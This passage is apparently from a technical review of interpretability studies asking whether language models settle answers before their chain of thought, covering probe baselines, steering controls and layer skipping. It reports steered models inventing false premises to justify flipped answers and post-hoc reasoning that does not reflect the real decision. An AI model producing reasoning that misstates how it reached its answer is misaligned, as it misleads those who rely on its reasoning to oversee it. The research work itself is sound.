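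BERT is also far smaller than Llama, so a difference between them may only show that a larger model understands math problems better. Stronger baselines would be a fine-tuned language model that reads the same text, or a probe trained on the activations of a different model of similar size. If Mistral's activations predicted Llama's mistakes as well as Llama's own did, the probe would be detecting hard problems rather than anything specific to Llama.

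*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found that larger readers aren't always better. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model answered logic questions about whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A linear probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of each response to predict whether the answer would be correct. Kirin excluded responses that had already stated an answer by then.

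The probe's AUROC was 0.758. From the same text, a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.641, and a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa-v3-large, another encoder, reached 0.770. But a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is larger than DeBERTa, reached only 0.552. A researcher who had tried only the Qwen model would have concluded that the text contained almost no information about whether a response was correct. DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labeled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last. These scores are uncertain because the test included only 45 wrong responses.

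No text-only baseline can fully settle whether the probe reads the model or solves the task itself. At temperature zero, the prompt determines the output, so beating a baseline shows only that the output is easier to extract from the activations than from the text.

### Two responses to the same question

A researcher can control for question difficulty by comparing a model's responses to the same question. If the model samples several responses and only some are correct, the researcher can check whether the probe gives the correct ones higher scores. Recognizing that the question is hard doesn't help the probe tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

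Kirin's study shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In the first set of questions, the hidden states seemed to add a great deal because the baseline, the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens, reached an AUROC of only 0.515. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and added features of each question to the baseline, such as its length and the number of proof steps. This baseline reached 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

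However, the probe did detect something besides question difficulty. Given two responses to the same question, it scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 test pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

Much of this signal may reflect how soon the model states its answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong response stated its answer first, and 52% otherwise. A classifier based on word frequencies did as well as the probe, so the signal was also present in the text. In two further tests, the probe scored 53% on school math and 57% on another version of the model, and both uncertainty intervals included chance.

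This control works only after the responses have begun to differ. At the end of the prompt, both responses share the same hidden state, so a probe there must give them the same score. Researchers can use matched prompts instead. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) keeps the evidence identical and changes only the question about cause and effect. It counts a pair as correct only if the probe classifies both versions correctly, so a probe that follows only the wording of the evidence fails.

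Villuri and colleagues built a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so a classifier that sees only the proposed position scores 0.50, no better than chance. The probe scored 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on paths too long for the model to follow. This suggests that the probe relies on the model's computation, although long paths would also be harder for a probe that solved the task itself.

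### New datasets

Testing a probe on a new dataset rules out cues specific to the old one. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this with 25 reasoning tasks. They copied hidden states from a chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded which states led it to the correct answer. Linear probes predicted from a state alone whether it would lead to the correct answer.

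With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type, and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. Changing the type of task therefore removed over half of their advantage over chance. Superficial cues may not explain this drop, because the model may represent arithmetic and spatial puzzles differently. The remaining advantage may reflect how close the model was to finishing its reasoning rather than anything about the answer. States near the end probably lead to the correct answer more often, and a probe could learn to recognize them in any task.

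A probe trained on faulty labels can also pass this control. Villuri and colleagues found that grading answers with rough rules created a signal that persisted on new datasets. Kirin provides a likely example of how this happens. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers to school math problems counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be graded were correct. Under the shorter limit, a probe meant to detect correctness could have done well by predicting which responses would be long, and it would probably do well on any other dataset with the same limit.

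### How the confounds distort layer curves

When a probe can solve the task itself, its layer curve may place the model's decision too early. Suppose the model with 850 correct answers has 32 layers, and its own choice becomes readable at layer 20. A weak probe agrees with the model 50% of the time until then. A stronger probe can work out the correct answer from layer 8 onward, so its agreement rises to 85% at layer 8 and to 100% at layer 20. If we place the decision where agreement first exceeds 80%, the weak probe puts it at layer 20 and the stronger probe puts it at layer 8. On the 150 errors alone, the stronger probe's agreement would be 0% from layer 8 to layer 19 and 100% at layer 20.

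The tuned lens has a similar problem, since a trained map can predict some tokens from the embeddings alone. Plotting a control at every layer can show where the probe clearly exceeds it. The comparison can also change how the layers rank. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words were easier to recognize there.

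Kirin's model is another example. It runs through its 48 layers several times, and each pass acts as extra depth. A probe at layer 8 had to pick the best of several finished answers, where guessing succeeds 28% of the time. It succeeded 40% of the time on the first pass and 63% on the third. On the first pass, however, a control probe trained on shuffled labels was only 6 points worse, and Kirin could not explain why the control beat chance. By the fourth pass, the gap between the two probes had grown to 19 points, so the improvement with depth seems real, even though the first-pass signal was weaker than the 40% suggested.

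Choosing the best layer by its test score adds a separate bias. If the probes at 33 layers each had a true accuracy of 70% and their results on 1,000 test questions were independent, the best would score about 73%. In practice, the probes are tested on the same questions and the layers share much of the same information, so the bias is smaller, but a point or two still matters when the probe only slightly outperforms the baseline.

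This probably affects Afzal and colleagues' comparison of hidden states with BERT. An appendix breaks down the results for the layers that did best on the test set, and for the Chinese school exercises the breakdown adds up to exactly the accuracies in the main results, 69.1% for Llama and 67.1% for Mistral. The hidden-state accuracies therefore seem to be the best of dozens of layers, whereas BERT was tested only once. Choosing the best layer could explain the 1.6-point advantage over BERT with Mistral, but not the advantages of 6.5 and 7.3 points with Llama.

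The choice also makes it uncertain which layer is best. Afzal and colleagues point out that layers 14 and 16 are among Llama's top five on all three sets of problems. For Mistral, only layer 18 is, and its top-five layers range from 7 to 28. A broad region of layers that predict success about equally well would explain this better than a specific place where the model represents whether it will succeed.

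Alkiek and colleagues instead chose one layer for each model size using MedQA and kept it for the other tasks, so their results on MedMCQA and BBH don't benefit from a search over layers.

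## Intervention experiments: does the model use what the probe reads?

Control experiments can show that a probe reads more than the wording of a question, but not that the model uses what the probe reads, because researchers only observe the activations. To test this, they have to alter the hidden states while the model runs and see whether its output changes.

### Readable but unused

A probe can predict a model's output from numbers that the model itself doesn't use. The later layers multiply the hidden state by their own matrices, which may ignore the numbers the probe relies on. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for questions about sports, and another is 1 if the model is inclined to answer "yes". If the model answers "yes" to 90% of sports questions and 10% of the others, a probe that reads only the first number can agree with the model 90% of the time. But if the later layers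 compute the answer from only the second number, changing the first would not change any answers.

The residual stream is likely to contain information that later layers don't use, because a result that the model used at layer 10, or never used, may still be there at layer 30.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The model may hold the same information in several directions or at several token positions. Changing one copy would then have little effect even though the model uses all of them.

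### Steering and its control

The most common intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen vector *w* to the hidden state:

*x*′(*l*) = *x*(*l*) + α*w*

The vector *w* is often the average state of runs that end in "yes" minus the average state of runs that end in "no". With α = 1, the push moves a state at the "no" average to the "yes" average, and a negative α pushes the other way. If the model then changes its answer in the expected direction, its later computation responds to *w*.

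A large enough push can upset the model whatever its direction. The usual control is a random vector *r* that is perpendicular to *w* and equally long:

*r* · *w* = 0 and |*r*| = |*w*|

Adding *r* disturbs the state as much as adding *w* does, but leaves the product *w* · *x* unchanged. If adding *r* flips as many answers as adding *w*, the disturbance causes the flips.

This control is fairly easy to beat. In a model whose vectors have 3,584 numbers, such as Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02, so nearly every random vector is close to perpendicular to anything the model represents. A vector that represents a real but unrelated distinction would be a stricter control.

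When there are only two possible answers, the control should flip at most about half of the model's answers, because that is what happens when the model is so disturbed that it answers at random. An intervention that flips 55% of the answers is therefore weak evidence that the model uses what the probe reads if the control flips 50%, but much stronger evidence if the control flips 5%.

### Yes/no answers before the reasoning

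*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* combines probing and steering on five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone), whether a conclusion about the order of some objects follows from the premises, whether an action is socially appropriate, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

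Each prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe reads the state at that last colon. The researchers averaged the states of 500 training questions by the model's eventual answer and scored each of 500 test questions by its cosine with the difference:

*w*(*l*) = mean of *x*(*l*) before "yes" − mean of *x*(*l*) before "no"

score = cos(*x*(*l*), *w*(*l*))

The options appeared in random order as A and B, so the probe had to predict the answer's meaning, not its letter. The table shows the AUC at the best layer and how much reasoning improved accuracy on average across the five models.

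| Task | Average gain from reasoning | Probe AUC across models |
|---|---|---|
| Social appropriateness | −0.2 points | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Sports | +9.4 points | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 points | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The researchers attribute the low values on logical deduction to the models working out these answers while they reason. This fits the comparison between tasks, though sports questions benefit from reasoning almost as much and are much easier to predict. But within logical deduction, a larger gain from reasoning goes with a higher AUC. Gemma 2 9B gains 24 points and has the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the lowest. The smaller model gets only 62% of these questions right, and its answers may be too erratic to predict.

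The anachronism results are good evidence that the probe follows the model's own answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gets only 67% of these questions right after reasoning, yet the probe predicts its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that had learned the correct answers instead would score well below 0.9.

Before steering, the researchers tested how easily these answers changed. They took 50 correct responses per model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, no more than 20% of the answers changed. The main exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, where 52% did. They then replaced the reasoning with a version that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, this changed between 52% and 78% of the answers, depending on the model, even though a probe can read the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning.

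### How many answers steering flipped

The researchers steered at the layer where the probe had performed best, using questions that the model had answered correctly. They raised the strength α from 2 to 20 in steps of 2. Under their formula, even the lowest strength shifts the activations by twice the distance between the "yes" and "no" averages. Many series ended before α reached 20 because the model stopped answering in the required format.

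The probe's direction flipped more answers than the perpendicular control for every model and task. The paper plots flip rates against intervention strength and gives no overall figure, but *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes them as more than half of cases. The control's flip rate generally leveled off around 50%, which is what guessing would produce. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B because random pushes flipped fewer of these larger models' answers, not because their probes were unusually effective.

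The comparison may even favor the control slightly, because its 50 questions included some the model had got wrong, and those answers are probably easier to flip.

### Invented premises

The steered models' text helps show how their answers changed. In one example, the model first rejects a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw. When steered toward "yes" with α = 8, it writes that Messi is a basketball player and accepts the sentence. In another, Gemma 2 2B correctly states that limes are the cheapest fruit at a stand, then rejects a statement saying so.

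The researchers had another language model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each flipped response contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. To check the judge's consistency, they drew 200 classified responses at random. The original classifications were:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

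The researchers argue that invented premises are evidence against a general breakdown, because the model has to choose a falsehood that supports the new answer. They also argue that when the premises are correct but the conclusion is wrong, the answer has changed without the reasoning changing. Both arguments are sensible for the responses they apply to. But more than half of the sample had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, as one would expect if the model's reasoning had broken down. The judge also classified nearly a fifth of the 200 cases differently the second time.

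A bigger limitation is that the researchers added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer. It may have changed the answer there without affecting any decision made before the reasoning. When the researchers decoded the vectors with the logit lens, they found words such as "impossible", "incompatible" and "unacceptable" among the top tokens for several models. Adding such a vector at every token could make the model more likely to write these words wherever they fit, and a model that has just written "impossible" will probably answer accordingly. The experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that the state before the reasoning normally does so. Adding the vector only at the colon would test this more directly. The researchers suggest a different test, in which they would stop adding the vector before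 the final answer.

The method worked poorly on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering flipped barely more answers than the control. The researchers suspect that reasoning models depend more on the text they write. GPT-OSS 20B's mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each token through only some of the model's feed-forward networks, could also be responsible.

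### Whether to call a tool

Some reasoning models do respond to steering. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's decision to call a tool, such as a weather service or a volume control, or to reply in words. Their main models were Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They left GPT-OSS 20B out of the steering experiments because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which they thought needed a different technique.

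They trained a logistic regression at about every fourth layer and at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the decision itself. They used layer 20 for both models, and the best results came from middle to late layers. Before the first reasoning token, the AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before the reasoning and at the end agreed more than 80% of the time.

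The prompts may explain much of the high early scores. One of the two benchmarks, BFCL, combines a set of requests that no available tool can handle with a set of simple requests that one of the tools can. A probe could predict most of the decisions by recognizing which set a request came from, and a text-only baseline could probably do the same.

To steer the model, Esakkiraja and colleagues again used the difference between two averages, taken just before the reasoning. They added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The table shows how many of 100 decisions changed at the highest steering strength, with reasoning switched on.

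| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

These figures range from 11% to 79%, while the abstract gives 7% to 79%. The highest values come from the one combination where α went up to 30 instead of 12, so the table can't show which model is easier to steer.

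The control was a direction of similar size that separates true from false statements in a logic dataset. It changed none of the decisions. This is a more meaningful comparison than a random vector, and the result suggests that few decisions change merely because the model runs again. But it is only one direction, and testing several unrelated ones would show how unusual the effect is.

In one example, a user asks the model to play a children's song when the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. With steering, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models judged the steered responses against the originals. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and 53 of those relied on invented facts, default values or intentions. The judges were not blind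 to the direction of steering, which may have influenced their verdicts.

Steering also changed far more decisions when Qwen3-4B reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the induced calls on When2Call fell from 62% to 29% and the suppressed ones from 49% to 18%. If the model completed its decision before reasoning, the rates would probably be similar in both modes. Reasoning probably increases the effect because the vector acts on hundreds of extra tokens and gradually changes what the model writes. The experiment therefore shows that the direction affects the decision, but much of that effect may come after the point where the probe first reads the direction.

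### An error signal that didn't improve answers

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a signal they could read but not use. Their linear probe predicts whether a model's solution to a competition math problem will be wrong, rather than what the answer will be. On Qwen2.5-3B's state at the end of the first reasoning step, the probe had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on word frequencies in the same step. The probe's score comes from 89 problems and has a 95% interval from 0.634 to 0.840. Word frequencies are also a weak baseline for mathematics, so the gap doesn't establish that the error can't be detected from the text.

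The best layer is in the upper third of the network in only four of the nine models Yuan and colleagues report on, although they say the signal is located there. In the other five, its relative depth ranges from 0.25 in Phi-3.5-mini to 0.57 in Qwen2.5-7B.

They tried to use the signal in four ways. The first was to change the state's component along the probe's direction, with *ŵ* for the probe's weights scaled to length 1:

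*x*′ = *x* − α(*x* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*

The 3B model's accuracy starts at 53% and stayed between 47% and 56%, while the 7B model's starts at 60% and stayed between 60% and 64%. Even with 200 problems per setting, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, so none of the changes is clearly real.

The formula is also an odd way to push a model toward correct answers. Setting α = 1 removes the component, but setting α = 8 multiplies it by −7. States with a positive component therefore move in the opposite direction from states with a negative one, and some presumably move toward error.

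Two of the other attempts don't test whether the model uses the signal. In one, Yuan and colleagues generated up to 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong. For the 3B model, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one solution was correct for 88% of the problems, so the probe was poor at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones to the same problem. This is a weakness in what the probe reads, regardless of whether the model uses it. In the other, they used the probe to flag likely errors and asked the model to revise. This didn't improve accuracy, and even revising only the solutions known to be wrong gained just one point.

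The last intervention, activation patching, inserted hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem, using problems that the model solved only some of the time. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to 35% with full replacement and to 0% with an equal mixture of old and new states. But two solutions to a problem usually contain different words at the same position, so the patch also replaced information the model needed to continue its own sentence. That would probably have ruined the output whether or not the model uses the error signal. The test was also small, as the reported accuracies are consistent with 23 problems for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model.

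Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal, but their results show only that it is hard to turn into better answers. A model could use the signal to express doubt or check a step and still not find the right answer. Steering a yes/no answer is much easier, since there is only one other answer to switch to. One could test whether a model uses the error signal by pushing its activations along it and counting how often the model hedges or starts over.

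### When the probe's direction is the wrong one to push

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, report a similar failure with better controls. They inserted a mistake into a correct chain of thought and let Gemma 2 9B continue. The model either ignored the mistake, corrected it openly, or carried it through to a wrong answer. A nonlinear probe at layer 28 of 42 detected with 86.2% accuracy whether the model carried the mistake through.

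They then steered the model at layer 21 along the weights of a logistic regression, across 11,556 responses. None of the 726 responses in which the model had ignored the mistake changed type. Where it had followed the mistake, it still did so in at least 92% of responses. The probe's direction worked no better than four random ones. Steering along eight directions at once, at the highest strength, changed 14 of the 57 responses in which the model had followed the mistake (about 25%, with an interval from 15% to 37%).

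The mistake remains in the text in all of these runs, and every later token can attend to it. Adding a vector to the states may therefore not be enough to stop the mistake from influencing the model's output.

The choice of vector may matter too. Both studies in which steering worked used the difference between two averages, whereas Yuan and colleagues and Jia and Mu used a classifier's weights, which can point in a different direction. Suppose the first number in a state is the signal plus some noise, the second is the noise alone, and the later layers use only the first. The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first, so part of a push along its weights changes a number that the later layers don't use. With thousands of such numbers, that part could be most of the push. Averaging largely cancels the noise, so the difference between averages points mostly along the first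 number. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jia and Mu also tried a set of directions that began with a difference between averages, and it moved fewer responses than the set built from probe weights.

### Skipping layers

Steering tests one direction at one layer. Skipping a layer tests everything that the layer contributes, and it doesn't require a probe. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They ran a text through the model once as usual and once without layer *s*, passing the state from layer *s*−1 straight on to layer *s*+1. For every later layer *l*, they compared its normal contribution to the residual stream, *c*(*l*), with its contribution in the altered run, *c*′(*l*):

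change(*l*) = |*c*(*l*) − *c*′(*l*)| / |*c*(*l*)|

They also measured how much the output probabilities changed. For both measurements, they took the largest value over all tokens and texts to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers contributed, while skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less but affected the output about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second-half layers work largely independently and refine the next-token probabilities.

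A second experiment separated a layer's effect on the current token from its effect on later ones. It skipped a layer only at tokens up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Layers in the first half of the model still had a clear influence on these later tokens, while layers in the second half had almost none, apart from a few at the very top.

The transformer architecture causes some decline with depth, because later positions can read a layer's output only in the layers above it. But this limit tightens gradually, and layer 45 still has 35 layers above it, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the sharp drop near the middle.

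The logit lens's KL divergence from the final distribution starts to fall at about the same depth, and its top five tokens begin to overlap with the model's. The lens is unreliable at early layers, so this would be weak evidence on its own. The evidence is more convincing because skipping layers, which needs no readout, gives a similar depth. The result also fits the patching test by Gupta and colleagues, in which the models settled on a set of options well before the final layer.

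The main results are maxima over ten school math problems from GSM8K. Adding texts can only raise a maximum, so a larger sample might reveal cases where the second half of the layers does matter to later tokens. The pattern was similar in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly built on one another, and the model seemed to start combining information from earlier tokens only around layer 40.

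Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems push the computation into deeper layers. They compared math problems of different difficulty and factual questions that require different numbers of steps, with 20 examples at each level. The depth at which layers influenced later tokens stayed the same across levels.

All of these runs used fixed text. When a model writes its own text, the second half of its layers helps choose each word, and every later position can attend to that word. The late layers can therefore strongly influence a later answer through the text, even if later tokens barely use the hidden states those layers produce.

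### Where a decision is formed

Layer-skipping experiments limit which layers could hold an early decision. Suppose a model like Llama 3.1 70B settles on an answer at the end of the prompt, writes two paragraphs and then states the answer. If later tokens get the answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, those states most likely have to contain it by the middle layers. An answer that first becomes readable at layer 70 would reach later tokens mainly through the next word the model writes. A probe's success at a middle layer is therefore more interesting than success near the top, at least for answers that lie many tokens ahead.

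Steering also shows that the model responds to some of the directions that probes find in a layer's activations, but it doesn't identify the layer where the signal arises. If steering at layer 20 changes the answer, an earlier layer may have written the signal and layer 20 may only carry it forward. The model may also recompute the answer from the text in later layers. Neither study that flipped answers reports the effect of steering at every layer.

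These signals are also less final than the word "decision" suggests. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Just before the model stated its recommendation, an activation oracle reading layer 18 of 36 gave "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in walking and in 5 of 6 that ended in driving. On unrelated prompts it gave "walk" only 4 times out of 23. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it. This is tentative, because only six of the runs tested ended in driving and the oracle may have been reacting to the question. Even when the oracle's input included the tokens that stated the recommendation to drive, it gave "drive" in only three of those six runs.

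For yes/no questions that need little reasoning, the evidence suggests that instruction-tuned models often lean toward an answer by the end of the prompt. A simple probe can read that lean, and shifting the activations along the same direction influences the model's answer. The model can still give the other answer, as the experiments with misleading reasoning show. For logic problems and for GPT-OSS 20B, there is much less reason to think that the answer exists before the model starts writing.

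A stricter test would patch activations only at the colon, replacing the state there with the state from a similar question that the model answers differently. The model would then write its reasoning without further intervention.
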